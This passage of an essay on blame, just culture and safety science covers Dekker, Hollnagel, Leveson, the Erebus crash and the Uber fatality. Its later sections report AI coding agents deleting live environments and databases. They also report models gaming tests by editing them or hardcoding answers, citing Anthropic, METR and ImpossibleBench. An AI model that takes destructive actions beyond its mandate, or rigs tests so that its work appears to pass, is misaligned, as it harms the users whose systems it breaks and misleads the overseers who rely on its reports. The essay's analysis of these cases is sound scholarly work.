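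Cromie reports that the staff, "at least in this company", reasoned in line with just culture, but the level of discipline they started from varied across the six sites in the comparison. People in North America were more punitive than people in Europe, newer staff were more punitive than longer-serving colleagues, and operational staff were more punitive than managers. The last result is surprising if one expects the line to move mainly because powerful people want to punish weaker ones.

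This fits the claim about standards well. The staff seem to have agreed on which kinds of facts matter but disagreed about how severe to be, much as two teachers can rank the same essays in the same order while one gives lower marks. So a worker at one site might get a warning for something that would go unpunished at another. The study is not evidence against there being facts about what George knew, because everyone who judged the case received the same ones.

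Real cases probably vary more than this. Cromie stresses that organizations judge culpability in stages, rather than in a single decision on fixed information. Someone first has to treat an incident as possibly culpable. People then gather information, put it into a form that decision-makers can use, interpret it together and decide on discipline. The scenarios supplied all the information at once, so they could reveal only differences that arise late in this process. At a real site, one investigator might learn that the company stocked only one of the correct tools, while another might never ask about it.

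### The charge of relativism

A critic of Dekker could point to the surgeon's three dead patients as a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's account. The critic might also argue that if all accounts are equally valid, then so is the account of a surgeon who falsifies the records, and nobody can object when a hospital dismisses an innocent nurse.

Dekker has written things that invite this charge. Darby quotes his principle that a just culture does not accept one account as "true" or "right" and others as wrong. Dekker (2007) also attributes the appeal of counting errors to "a naive realism", after noting that such counts can be used to prove physicians 7,500 times less safe than gun owners. That absurd comparison discredits a way of counting, but it doesn't settle whether a particular physician gave the wrong drug. The principle about accounts is sensible if it means that an investigator should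 hear everyone before deciding. If it means that no account is ever more accurate than another, it undermines Dekker's own proposal about who should judge. A theatre nurse is worth consulting about a surgeon because she saw things that an administrator did not, and that would be no advantage if her account could not be more accurate than the administrator's.

Dekker would probably reply that we should choose between accounts by how they affect safety and justice, and need not ask which is true. The paper does recommend looking for accounts that are more "constructive". This works when all the available accounts are accurate and we only have to choose which to emphasize, as may have been the case with the New Zealand hospital. It doesn't work in general, because an account usually has to be true to be useful. For example, more training would help the surgeon's future patients only if the surgeon's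 skills were the problem.

The philosopher John Searle's account of money suggests how people can create a category and still misapply it. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he observes that a banknote is money only because people collectively treat such notes as money. Yet whether a particular note is genuine is a matter of fact, and a forger who sincerely believes his counterfeit is genuine is wrong. Gross negligence could be similar. It would not exist without laws and courts, but once they exist, a court can apply the category wrongly.

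Money is a favourable example for Searle's point, because we can check where a note was printed. "Reasonable care" has no equally sharp test, so his point works best in extreme cases. A technician who turns up drunk to repair an aircraft has failed to take reasonable care by any standard an airline could defend. In borderline cases, there may be no correct answer until someone with authority gives one. The appeal judges in A Coruña split two to one over Adif's former safety official, and part of their disagreement was about what the rules had required of him.

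Ian Hacking, a Canadian philosopher, complained in *The Social Construction of What?* (1999) that people who call something socially constructed often fail to say whether they mean the idea or the thing. In one of his examples, child abuse, the concept has a fairly recent history and people keep changing what it covers, but the abuse is real. In the same way, people invented the category of "violation" and attached penalties to it, but they did not invent what George knew about the tool. Hacking also gives Dekker some support, because he argues that classifying people can change how they behave, and Dekker's evidence that prosecutions silence other workers is an example. But classifying people can't change what they knew beforehand.

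### Objections from safety research

Le Coze discusses criticisms of the new view from several research traditions and also finds it ambiguous, with three versions in Dekker's work alone. A criticism of one version may therefore not apply to another.

This is partly true of *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (Hopkins, 2023), which attacks a later book by Dekker. Hopkins defends Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which an accident happens only when several barriers fail together, like slices of cheese whose holes line up. Dekker had complained that moral labels such as "unsafe act" and "violation" have become part of this way of thinking. Hopkins replies that the model is used to find the causes of errors, such as a dial too poorly lit to read, not to blame people for them. If that is right, investigators can use Reason's categories to explain an accident without deciding what anyone deserves. But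 Reason's decision tree is separate from the model Hopkins defends. It ranks people by culpability, so Dekker's argument against clear lines still applies to it.

Hopkins' account of causes is more useful against the stronger forms of constructionism. Like Rasmussen, Hopkins accepts that investigators choose which causes to report for practical reasons, and recommends reporting those that someone could control. But Hopkins still requires that the accident would not have happened without each cause they report. Hopkins also agrees with Dekker that hindsight distorts blame, especially in negligence cases, but argues that it helps with prevention because investigators can see what the people involved could not.

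The best-known case for keeping some blame is *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* (2009), by the American physicians Wachter and Pronovost. Their main example is hand-washing. In *Physician Accountability for Violation of Safety Rules* (The Health Care Blog, 2009), Wachter puts compliance at most hospitals between 30 and 70 per cent, even where there is an alcohol gel dispenser every two feet. His hospital would suspend a doctor for failing to sign discharge paperwork, but would do nothing to one who for five years chose not to clean their hands. Both physicians agree that most errors call for better systems, but they regard "no blame" as a tool for making care safer and think it is sometimes the wrong one.

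Their proposal would apply to people who keep breaking a reasonable rule after education and counselling have failed. According to Neerukonda (2011), in *Medical Error and Individual Accountability*, the penalties they suggest include losing the right to practise at the hospital for a week or two, and they want doctors, nurses and technicians to face the same consequences. A hospital can choose, announce and apply such a standard without culpability being an inherent property of not washing one's hands. Outcome bias has less influence here than in most decisions about blame, because the penalty doesn't depend on whether any patient caught an infection.

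Wachter put the question to Dekker in the PSNet interview. Dekker called punishment a last resort and wanted to be completely convinced that the hospital had ruled out every reasonable explanation in the system, from workload to the colouring of the soap and the disinfectant. Dekker was willing to discuss any cases that remained. Dekker therefore accepts that a doctor could have no good excuse, and the two disagree mostly about how much a hospital must prove before it punishes anyone. Dekker's standard seems too high, because a hospital can always find one more thing to improve. Wachter worried that it would let doctors opt out of a rule because they did not like the soap. Dekker called that attitude "nonsense", but wanted to know how medical schools had allowed it to develop. Dekker worried more about managers, who can put up the washbasins, remind everyone of the rules and then treat whatever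 goes wrong as somebody else's responsibility.

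## What organizations gain from blaming an individual

A manager who can blame an accident on somebody else avoids embarrassment and may also avoid larger changes to the organization. The organization can retrain or dismiss a careless worker and keep the same equipment, budget and management, but it may have to replace faulty equipment everywhere.

Dekker writes that finding someone culpable can serve several purposes. It can protect powerful people after an accident has exposed weaknesses that a whole industry would find expensive to fix. It can also calm a public that has begun to doubt whether anyone controls the technology. Dekker takes these ideas from sociologists and historians and doesn't measure how often they explain why someone was blamed.

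Deterrence is a more respectable reason for blaming an individual. In 1996, mechanics loaded oxygen generators without safety caps onto a ValuJet airliner, and 110 people died in the fire and crash that followed. The editor of *Aviation Week and Space Technology* supported the prosecution, arguing that people needed "some fear" of being charged for not doing their jobs correctly. Dekker replies that people with this fear still make errors but stop reporting them.

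Blaming an individual can also limit an organization's liability, though less so if the organization employs that person. Employers usually have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work, so an airline that proves its pilot careless may still owe money to the passengers' families. The aircraft's manufacturer gains more from blaming the pilot, because it doesn't employ the pilot.

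### The Erebus crash

On 28 November 1979, a DC-10 operated by the state-owned airline Air New Zealand flew into the slopes of Mount Erebus during a sightseeing flight over Antarctica, killing all 257 people on board. According to NZHistory, Ron Chippindale, the chief inspector of air accidents, reported in 1980 that the probable cause was pilot error. He believed that the crew had been uncertain of their position.

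Justice Peter Mahon then held a public inquiry that sat for 75 days, and he reached a very different conclusion in the New Zealand Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission to Inquire into the Crash* (1981). About six hours before take-off, the airline had changed the destination coordinates in the computer that would steer the aircraft, without telling the crew. The night before, the captain, T. J. Collins, had plotted the old route, which ran down the middle of McMurdo Sound, well away from Mount Erebus. The new route led straight to the mountain, which the aircraft would hit at any altitude below 12,450 feet, according to erebus.co.nz's *Chippindale Report*. Under low cloud, the snow-covered slope ahead looked like flat ground.

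Mahon identified ten circumstances that were all necessary for the crash. He considered only two of them blameworthy. The airline had given Collins no map with the track drawn on it, and it had changed the track without telling him. Mahon attributed the change less to the staff who made it than to "incompetent administrative airline procedures". He cleared the crew completely.

He also found that the chief executive had decided soon after the crash that the crew alone were to blame. The airline did not publicly admit changing the coordinates until the inquiry began, and its witnesses accused the dead pilots of a long series of blunders. The regulator, the Civil Aviation Division, defended itself mainly with one of these accusations, that Collins had descended below the official minimum altitudes of 16,000 and 6,000 feet. But earlier flights had also gone much lower, and Mahon concluded that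 responsible officials at the regulator knew this.

The pilots' part in the accident was also much better documented than the managers'. The cockpit voice recorder preserved what the crew said as they descended. The chief executive ran the airline by word of mouth, and the instruction to change the coordinates was verbal too. Mahon received only two documents showing what the flight operations staff decided or told each other about the flight. After the crash, the chief executive ordered staff to collect all papers on the Antarctic flights and shred surplus copies, to keep them from the press. An employee collected the first officer's briefing papers from his home the next morning, and nobody has seen them since.

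Mahon imagined what would have happened if the cloud had parted in time for the crew to see the mountain and climb away. He thought the airline's staff would then have been on the defensive, and that nobody would have said much about pilot error in front of the pilots.

Mahon went further and accused the airline's witnesses of "an orchestrated litany of lies". The Court of Appeal ruled in December 1981 that this finding exceeded his jurisdiction and breached natural justice, according to The Press' *Appeal background* (1983). erebus.co.nz's *Privy Council Judgement* explains that one of the rules he had broken was the duty to hear the other side. Mahon resigned as a judge and appealed to the Privy Council, which ruled against him in 1983. LawLink (2020) reports that the Privy Council accepted he was entitled to find several officers' evidence false, but rejected the idea of a planned deception.

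Mahon warned against inferring pilot error too readily from incomplete facts, but he seems to have inferred a plot in much the same way. An organization can end up blaming its pilots without anyone planning it, if each manager separately plays down their own part in the accident.

The crew's innocence remained in dispute too. Chippindale listed 66 disagreements with Mahon's report. According to NZHistory's *Court action following Erebus disaster inquiry*, an American judge in 1988 dismissed a claim against the US government over its air traffic controllers and concluded that the crash "was the fault of Air New Zealand and of the flight crew". Chippindale's report also disclosed the changed course and criticized the regulator, so it would be unfair to treat it as a favour to the authorities.

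Vink, in *Unravelling the Complexities of Justice*, considers Erebus typical. Vink reviewed hundreds of cases in which just culture had failed after a major accident, and found that the media or the courts blamed individuals while organizations usually escaped responsibility. Because these cases had all gone badly, they can't show how often this happens after accidents in general. Vink also writes that Air New Zealand and the government escaped responsibility for almost 40 years, until the government apologized in 2019. That overlooks Mahon, who publicly blamed the airline within a year and a half of the crash.

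### The moral crumple zone

The DC-10's navigation system worked as designed and precisely followed the wrong coordinates. When automation contributes to an accident, the nearest human operator often takes the blame for the whole system. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense, even if nobody intends it to.

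One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disengaged, leaving the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The official investigators also found problems with training and with the feedback the pilots received, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

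Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot meets the standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still worked correctly by definition, so only the pilot can have failed. American rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls.

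Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, months of investigation had already pointed to the manufacturer. The technicians also couldn't see that the machine had malfunctioned. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly right after a well-publicized accident, and where the operator seems to have had a chance to step in.

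A few cases and their news coverage can show that this happens, but not how often. Experiments on how people divide blame between drivers and cars test the idea more directly.

The most recent fatal case in Elish's article was still unresolved when it was published. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Within days, the police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognize Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the emergency braking Volvo had built into the car, which would probably have stopped it in time.

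Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, and in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. As at Angrois, the courts convicted only the person at the controls.

There was evidence against Vasquez. Video showed her looking down shortly before the impact, and the police said her phone had been streaming a television show. Her job was to watch the road. But Uber had designed that job, and decades of research had shown that people who supervise automation lose concentration and are bad at taking over in an emergency. If prosecutors consider only whether the driver was watching, they leave out the company's decision to rely on her.

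### Amazon and the Kiro coding tool

The *Financial Times* article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, February 2026) reports that Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon makes and sells, caused a 13-hour outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the outage was "the result of user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

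The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. Amazon called Kiro's involvement a coincidence rather than denying it. It said that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees told Rosner-Uddin that AI tools received the same permissions as the people using them, and that nobody had required the usual approval from a second person. The affected service, which helps customers track their cloud costs, went down in only one region.

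Amazon argues that any developer tool with those permissions, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. That is true, but someone else with the same permissions might not have deleted the environment. The outage required both the permissions and the decision to delete, and Amazon explained only the permissions. Neither side has said what the engineer asked for or what Kiro took the environment to be, so we can't tell whether this was an AI mistake, misalignment or a reasonable plan that went badly.

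Amazon's remedy also went beyond the engineer by introducing mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Like the Spanish Commission's advice on automatic braking, this remedy suggests a broader view of the cause than the official label does.

Amazon told Rosner-Uddin that the cause was user error "in both instances", and that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Its own post then called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". These statements may be consistent, but someone who read only the post would not learn that Amazon had acknowledged two incidents.

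A similar dispute followed in March over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal briefing note that listed "novel GenAI usage" among the contributing factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports, crediting the *Financial Times*, that someone deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting the note was written for. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) also reports the deletion, but credits CNBC. The deletion might have been a cover-up or the correction of a premature guess.

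Amazon said that only one of the outages involved AI and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's explanation illustrates Rasmussen's stop rule, because the search for a cause could as easily have stopped at the wiki or the tool as at the engineer. Amazon did look beyond the engineer when it admitted that its own systems had given the error a broader impact than it should have had.

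### Which label suits a company

A company that sells an AI product benefits from blaming "user error" because it can keep selling the product unchanged. The explanation helps less if the user followed the instructions or the company has advertised that the product needs no supervision. In the Kiro case, Amazon was both the seller and the user's employer, so blaming the user protected the tool but somewhat damaged Amazon's reputation for engineering.

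If no user did anything obviously wrong, a developer may prefer to call the failure an accident. The developer then admits that the model is fallible, but suggests that its goals were sound and that it needs only a correction. If the developer found misalignment instead, it might have to reconsider how it trained the model, or whether to release it.

Companies can benefit from using the word "misalignment", despite their reasons to avoid it. Suppose a company gives an agent access to customer records that it doesn't need, switches off the approval step, and finds that the agent has knowingly deleted the records against its instructions. The company can present this as an unsolved scientific problem that affects every developer. That explanation may be accurate, and a model with its own intentions makes a more interesting story than a badly configured account. But it draws attention away from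 the access and the approval step, which the company could have fixed in an afternoon.

Critics also have motives for how they describe a failure. A journalist gets a better story from a rogue agent than from a permissions error, and people suing an AI company will prefer whichever description makes the company look negligent.

These labels are easy to swap because they describe different things and more than one can apply to the same incident. Nolan describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, lost a website's live database while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A set-up mistake on a new laptop had confused the agent about which systems were real and which were safe to delete. The user's error led to an AI mistake, assuming the agent didn't realize what it was deleting. Even if an agent in that position had known, the set-up mistake would still have been the user's.

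### When a convenient label is true

Grigorev blamed himself, writing that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed safety checks by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish. He had no obvious interest in protecting Anthropic. Amazon's similar explanation of the Kiro outage might be equally accurate, even though Amazon sells Kiro.

A motive makes a label less informative, which is different from making it false. Suppose that half of a company's outages are really due to user error and half to its AI. The company says "user error" in 95 per cent of the first kind and, because it suits the company, in 80 per cent of the second. When it says "user error", the probability that this is true rises only from 50 to about 54 per cent:

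P(user error | company says so) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

The statement is almost no evidence about the cause, but it hasn't made user error less likely. In the other cases, where the company blames its AI, the probability that the AI was responsible is 80 per cent. Admissions against interest therefore deserve more weight than denials, and companies do make them, as Amazon did about its own systems. Companies can also change their minds. Anthropic did so in 2026 about how to label its own security incidents.

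Outsiders can better check whom a company blames for an accident if the company also publishes the record of what happened. Between 2015 and 2017, Google released reports of accidents involving its self-driving cars and attributed all but one of them to human drivers. Elish noticed that a surprising number were rear-end collisions. Perhaps these are common in stop-and-go traffic, but the cars may also have driven more cautiously than the people behind them expected. If so, Google might have been right to blame the human drivers under the traffic rules, but its explanation would have omitted how its own cars drove.

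## The trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness, and whether success and failure share causes

When Renfe and Adif switched off the on-board half of ERTMS in 2012, they gave up some protection to avoid unwanted stops and delays. In *The ETTO Principle* (2009), Erik Hollnagel calls a choice like this an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, or ETTO. He argues that people and organizations make such trade-offs frequently or even always, and that these trade-offs explain both why work usually succeeds and why it sometimes ends in an accident.

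The book describes a trade-off between how much time and effort people spend preparing for an activity and how much they spend doing it. People lean towards thoroughness when safety or quality matters most, and towards efficiency when output does. Nobody can maximize both at once, and an activity needs a minimum of each to succeed. A surgeon, for example, has to read enough of the patient's notes to know which knee to operate on, but has to stop reading at some point in order to operate.

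Hollnagel lists typical reasons people give for taking a shortcut: something looks fine, it is normally OK, there is no time to check it now, someone else has already checked it, or someone else will check it later. If two inspectors each rely on the other's check, neither inspects anything.

Organizations also take shortcuts. Many ask staff to report only what goes wrong, and managers then take silence to mean that all is well. Managers may also order cuts to "unnecessary" costs without saying which ones, or announce that safety comes first when everyone knows that meeting the schedule takes priority. *Principle 7. Trade-offs*, part of a guide to systems thinking in safety, describes air traffic controllers whose goals conflict, so no compromise can satisfy all of them. If the result falls outside agreed standards, people can easily judge the controller by one goal and forget the others.

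Most shortcuts work, and people who take them get more done. When one ends badly, an investigator may call it an error, even though nobody objected when the same person took it the day before. Hollnagel therefore rejects the assumption that failures and successes have different causes.

### From Mach to Safety-II

The idea that success and failure share causes is older than safety research. The Austrian physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach wrote in *Knowledge and Error* (1905) that "knowledge and error flow from the same mental sources" and that only success can tell them apart. Reason, the psychologist whose categories Dekker attacks, quoted this approvingly in *Human Error*, so he too accepted some version of it. A pilot's habit of assuming that a familiar-looking switch is the right one saves a little time on each flight, but the same habit causes an error when the switch is the wrong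 one.

Mach was writing about knowledge, but Hollnagel applied the idea to whole workplaces and drew a practical conclusion from it. He had expressed doubts about "human error" in 1983, and in *The Emperor's New Clothes*, Hollnagel and Amalberti (2001) recommended avoiding the term and studying how to control variations in performance. One problem with the term, as Dekker also points out, is that people use it variously to mean a cause, an effect or a judgment. Vinson (2006), in *Failures and ETTO*, quotes an early statement of Hollnagel's view that people sometimes fail because the context and conditions of their work vary.

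Hollnagel later turned this into a programme for managing safety, called Safety-II. It aims for as many things as possible to go right, and its followers study everyday work as well as accidents. Hollnagel calls the conventional approach Safety-I, which aims for as few things as possible to go wrong. The programme has attracted particular interest in health care, where the white paper *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) set it out.

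Hospitals provide some of the best examples of the trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness. *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022) describes emergency departments whose official procedures assume there is enough capacity for everyone who arrives. When there isn't, clinicians order tests early, switch between patients while results are pending, and decide who can wait. These adjustments are always approximate, and some will look inadequate in hindsight. But a department that banned them would soon have more patients waiting than it could hold.

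In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2025) find that the old view persists among engineers who treat this sort of variability as a liability, and they argue that trying to control it can make the problem worse.

### What 100,000 jobs would show

The claim that success and failure share causes is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose that the staff of a maintenance company do 100,000 jobs, each of which is supposed to end with a check. They skip the check 80 per cent of the time. Harm follows one in 10,000 skipped checks and one in 50,000 completed ones. On average, the results would be:

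| | Jobs | Accidents | Jobs without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check skipped | 80,000 | 8 | 79,992 |
| Check completed | 20,000 | 0.4 | 19,999.6 |

About 95 per cent of the accidents follow a skipped check (8 out of 8.4), but workers also skip the check in 80 per cent of the jobs that end well, and 99.99 per cent of skipped checks do no harm. So we should compare the 95 per cent with 80 per cent, not with zero. An investigator who reported only the 95 per cent would be right, but many readers would conclude that the workers were reckless. Dekker similarly writes that organizations reveal "messy interiors" whether or not they are heading for an accident. Investigators who visit only the ones that had an accident will find plenty of mess and may take it for the explanation.

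Skipping the check still makes harm five times as likely. If the staff completed every check, they would have two accidents instead of 8.4, assuming the extra accidents result from skipping the check rather than from, say, the rush that led people to skip it. That would take 80,000 more checks, or 12,500 for each accident prevented. At five minutes a check, preventing one accident would take about 1,040 hours of work. This seems well worth doing to prevent fatal accidents, but not to prevent scratched paint.

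Suppose that one job in 10,000 leaves a dangerous defect and that the check catches four defects out of five. This gives exactly the rates above. The eight harmful skips then differ from the other 79,992 only because a defect was present. The eight workers did what their colleagues did, and nobody who skipped the check knew whether there was a defect. It would be unfair to punish only the eight, and here Hollnagel's claim supports what the experiments on outcome bias suggest.

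The claim is wrong if it means that successes and failures share all their causes. Every accident in the example requires a defect as well as a check that was skipped or missed the defect, and there was no defect in the cases where skipping the check did no harm. The claim is also wrong if it means that preventing the shortcut wouldn't help, since completing every check would prevent about three-quarters of the accidents.

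"Success" can also mean either getting more work done or doing it safely. The skipped checks helped the company finish more jobs but didn't make any job safer. The emergency clinicians' adjustments do both, because seeing the sickest patients first protects patients and keeps the queue moving. Hollnagel's argument that adjustments make work succeed is therefore stronger for the emergency department than for the maintenance company. A manager who knows only that the work usually goes well can't tell whether a shortcut improves safety or only output.

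### Leveson's critique

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who contributed to the accident report on the space shuttle *Columbia*, has written the most detailed attack on Safety-II. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) calls Safety-I a straw man, having never met an engineer in 40 years of safety engineering who believed that designers could foresee and prevent everything that might go wrong. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, adds that Hollnagel coined the label and that hardly anyone outside the Safety-II community uses it, so the debate has only one side. This criticism of how Hollnagel describes engineers is fair, but it is less convincing as a defence of everybody else, since many officials still attribute nearly all road crashes to drivers.

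Leveson also rejects the claim that success and failure share causes. When a driver hits the car in front, investigators need to know why this driver didn't brake in time. They already know why drivers usually brake in time, so studying that would waste their time. Leveson denies that behaviour within safe limits and behaviour that crosses them are "things happening in the same way".

But one of Leveson's own reasons why drivers usually don't crash supports Hollnagel's argument. Sometimes the driver wasn't paying attention, but there was nobody in front. That driver behaved just like one who crashed. Investigators also don't always know how work usually goes. If they assumed that the maintenance staff normally completed the check, they would badly misread the 95 per cent.

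The two sides also use "cause" differently. Leveson follows John Stuart Mill, who defined a cause as the whole set of conditions sufficient to produce the effect. On this definition, a success and a failure can't have the same cause, because at least one condition must have differed. Hollnagel is referring to just one of those conditions, what people did, which is often the same in successes and failures.

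Leveson's account of a crash at Warsaw is close to Hollnagel's position. An Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain and failed to slow down in time because its software prevented the pilots from using reverse thrust. Reverse thrust is dangerous in the air, so the designers had programmed the software to block it until certain conditions showed that the aircraft had landed. That day, for unusual reasons, those conditions were not met. Nothing had broken, and the rule that contributed to the crash had been designed to prevent accidents.

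Leveson's warning about learning from success is harder to answer. In her example, a wife stops checking the fuel gauge because her husband always fills the car's tank before coming home, and one day she runs out of petrol far from a station. The maintenance staff could make the same mistake. A worker who skips the check 1,600 times has about an 85 per cent chance of never causing an accident, compared with 97 per cent for one who completes it as often. Most workers who skip it will therefore never cause an accident, and they may well conclude that the check is pointless.

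Leveson proposes designing systems so that variations in performance are safe and safety conflicts with output as little as possible. An interlock, for example, can stop a machine from restarting until maintenance is finished. She argues that safety and productivity go together in the long term. That may be true of a well-designed interlock, but she concedes that such barriers can also block actions that operators need to take. People can also find them annoying enough to remove, as happened with ERTMS.

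Most replies propose a compromise. Verhagen and colleagues accept that safety science is too diverse to fit under one label, and suggest using both approaches. Checklists and strict instructions suit repeatable work, while a team treating a patient with several illnesses needs more freedom. Lawton (2018) had already argued, in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, that poor practice in the name of Safety-I was no reason to dismiss the systems thinking behind it. *Safety III; more of a prequel than a sequel*, a response on the Danish patient safety site patientsikkerhed.dk, observes that Leveson draws on methods from the Second World War, though their age doesn't make them wrong.

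Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, finds that the literature on all these approaches pays only limited attention to risk. This is a serious gap because, in the maintenance example, whether to insist on the check depends far more on the two accident rates than on what people usually do and what usually happens. The compromise has not ended the dispute, since *Safety III* (2026), a newer paper with the same main title as Leveson's, still presents Safety-II as the opposite of systems engineering.

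### What researchers have tested

In *The Emperor has no clothes* (2020), M. D. Cooper found no peer-reviewed evidence that Safety-II or related approaches reduce injuries. Cooper cites a review of 472 publications on resilience engineering, the field that Safety-II comes from, which did not report any that demonstrated an effect on safety performance. Another review, of 46 works on safety management, found that quantitative tests were "entirely missing". Verhagen and colleagues, who are much more sympathetic to Safety-II, also say that studies developing and testing interventions seem scarce.

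Some of Cooper's other arguments are weaker. Cooper calculates that if 99.9 per cent of America's 125 million workers came to no harm in a year, 125,000 could still die, whereas 5,333 actually died in 2019. The calculation is right that a high success rate can hide many deaths. But Cooper presents the gap between 125,000 and 5,333 as an illustration of what a focus on failures can achieve, even though nobody had any reason to expect 125,000 deaths.

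Cooper also cites deep-sea fishing, where skippers decide alone and keep fishing in increasingly dangerous weather. The rate of fatal incidents is about half as high with formal safety structures. This is evidence against leaving safety entirely to the people doing the work, but it isn't a test of Safety-II, because nobody had introduced Safety-II on those boats.

The programme is hard to test partly because its main method is descriptive. The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) maps how variations in one task affect others. Verhagen and colleagues find that it gives little guidance on what to do next, and that advice to "dampen" variability sounds a lot like Safety-I. They also think it paradoxical to judge Safety-II by counting adverse events, and suggest assessing abilities such as learning and responding instead. But a hospital could get better at both without harming fewer patients,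 so evaluations would still need to count harm.

The narrower claim about shared causes is easier to test. Researchers need to know how often people take a shortcut before accidents and how often they take it when no accident follows. In the maintenance example, skipped checks outnumber completed ones by 20 to 1 among jobs that ended in accidents and by 4 to 1 among other jobs, which gives the fivefold difference in risk. Studying only accidents or only successful work would supply just one of these ratios. Hollnagel is therefore right that safety researchers need to study ordinary work, but they also need to study failures.

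Dingus and colleagues did something similar for driving in *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (2016). They put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 Americans and compared the moments before 905 crashes with samples of ordinary driving. The drivers were doing something distracting about half the time, nearly always without consequences. Yet distraction roughly doubled the odds of a crash compared with alert, attentive and sober driving, and using a hand-held phone multiplied them by 3.6. So distraction is a normal part of successful driving and also a cause of crashes, much like the skipped checks.

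### Models trained to finish tasks

Hollnagel regarded the trade-off as a characteristic of people and their organizations, and held that machines can make it only if it is designed or programmed into them. Language-model agents are hard to classify this way because developers train much of their behaviour without specifying it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. For programming tasks, the score often comes from automated tests. Training on these scores can teach a model to keep trying when its code fails, but it can also teach the model to pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

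Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, published in February 2025, that the model sometimes changed the tests or wrote code that simply returned the answers needed to pass them. It typically did so after several failed attempts at a proper solution. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

How often a model cheats also depends on the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), by the evaluation organization METR, reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at another set, mostly software tasks. METR thought the main reason was that o3 could see the whole scoring program in the first set. The model had the same training in both cases, so training alone can't explain the difference, just as the skipped check alone can't explain an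 accident.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, October 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one version. On a simpler set, its pass rate fell from about 90 per cent to about 1 per cent when the prompt firmly told it to stop and report a faulty test. Even if the same training produces both persistence and cheating, developers may be able to get persistence without accepting cheating.

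## Why people routinely break rules: work as imagined and work as done

Suppose the maintenance company whose staff skip 80 per cent of their checks has a rule requiring those checks. Its staff break the rule 80,000 times in 100,000 jobs, while a manager who has read only the procedure believes they check everything. Safety researchers call the manager's picture "work as imagined", the job as procedures and managers describe it, and distinguish it from "work as done", the job as people carry it out.

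Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, compared work as imagined with work as done on six wards in two Australian hospitals. They first mapped every step nurses were supposed to take when giving medicines through the hospital's electronic system, using written policies, training sessions and advice from the people who introduced it. They then observed nurses during 91 shifts or parts of shifts and asked about any departure from the map. Workarounds were routine, though some nurses denied using or tolerating them. Most nurses felt torn, because they disliked departing from policy but thought a good nurse sometimes had to.

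### Four kinds of violation

Reason became interested in violations after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. The reactor's operators had deliberately switched off one safety system after another to finish testing a device that was itself meant to improve safety. Reason, in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, sorts violations by why people commit them. Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues (2016), in *Bending The Rules*, use nearly the same categories to report fieldwork from the 1990s among Shell's offshore workers. Neither prescribes exactly one remedy for each kind, but their advice suggests the following:

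| Kind | Why people break the rule | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | The group treats the shortcut as normal | Nurses scan a barcode on a sheet of paper instead of the one on the patient's wristband | Make the official way the quickest way, or drop the rule |
| Optimizing | They gain speed, ease or excitement | A ship's officer passes close to another vessel to show off | Make dull work more varied and remove needlessly strict rules |
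| Situational | The workplace makes it hard to comply | A worker improvises because the specified tool is missing | Plan the work and supply the tools, staff and time it needs |
| Exceptional | Something rare and urgent happens | A worker jumps into a gas-filled pit to rescue a colleague | Rehearse emergencies realistically |

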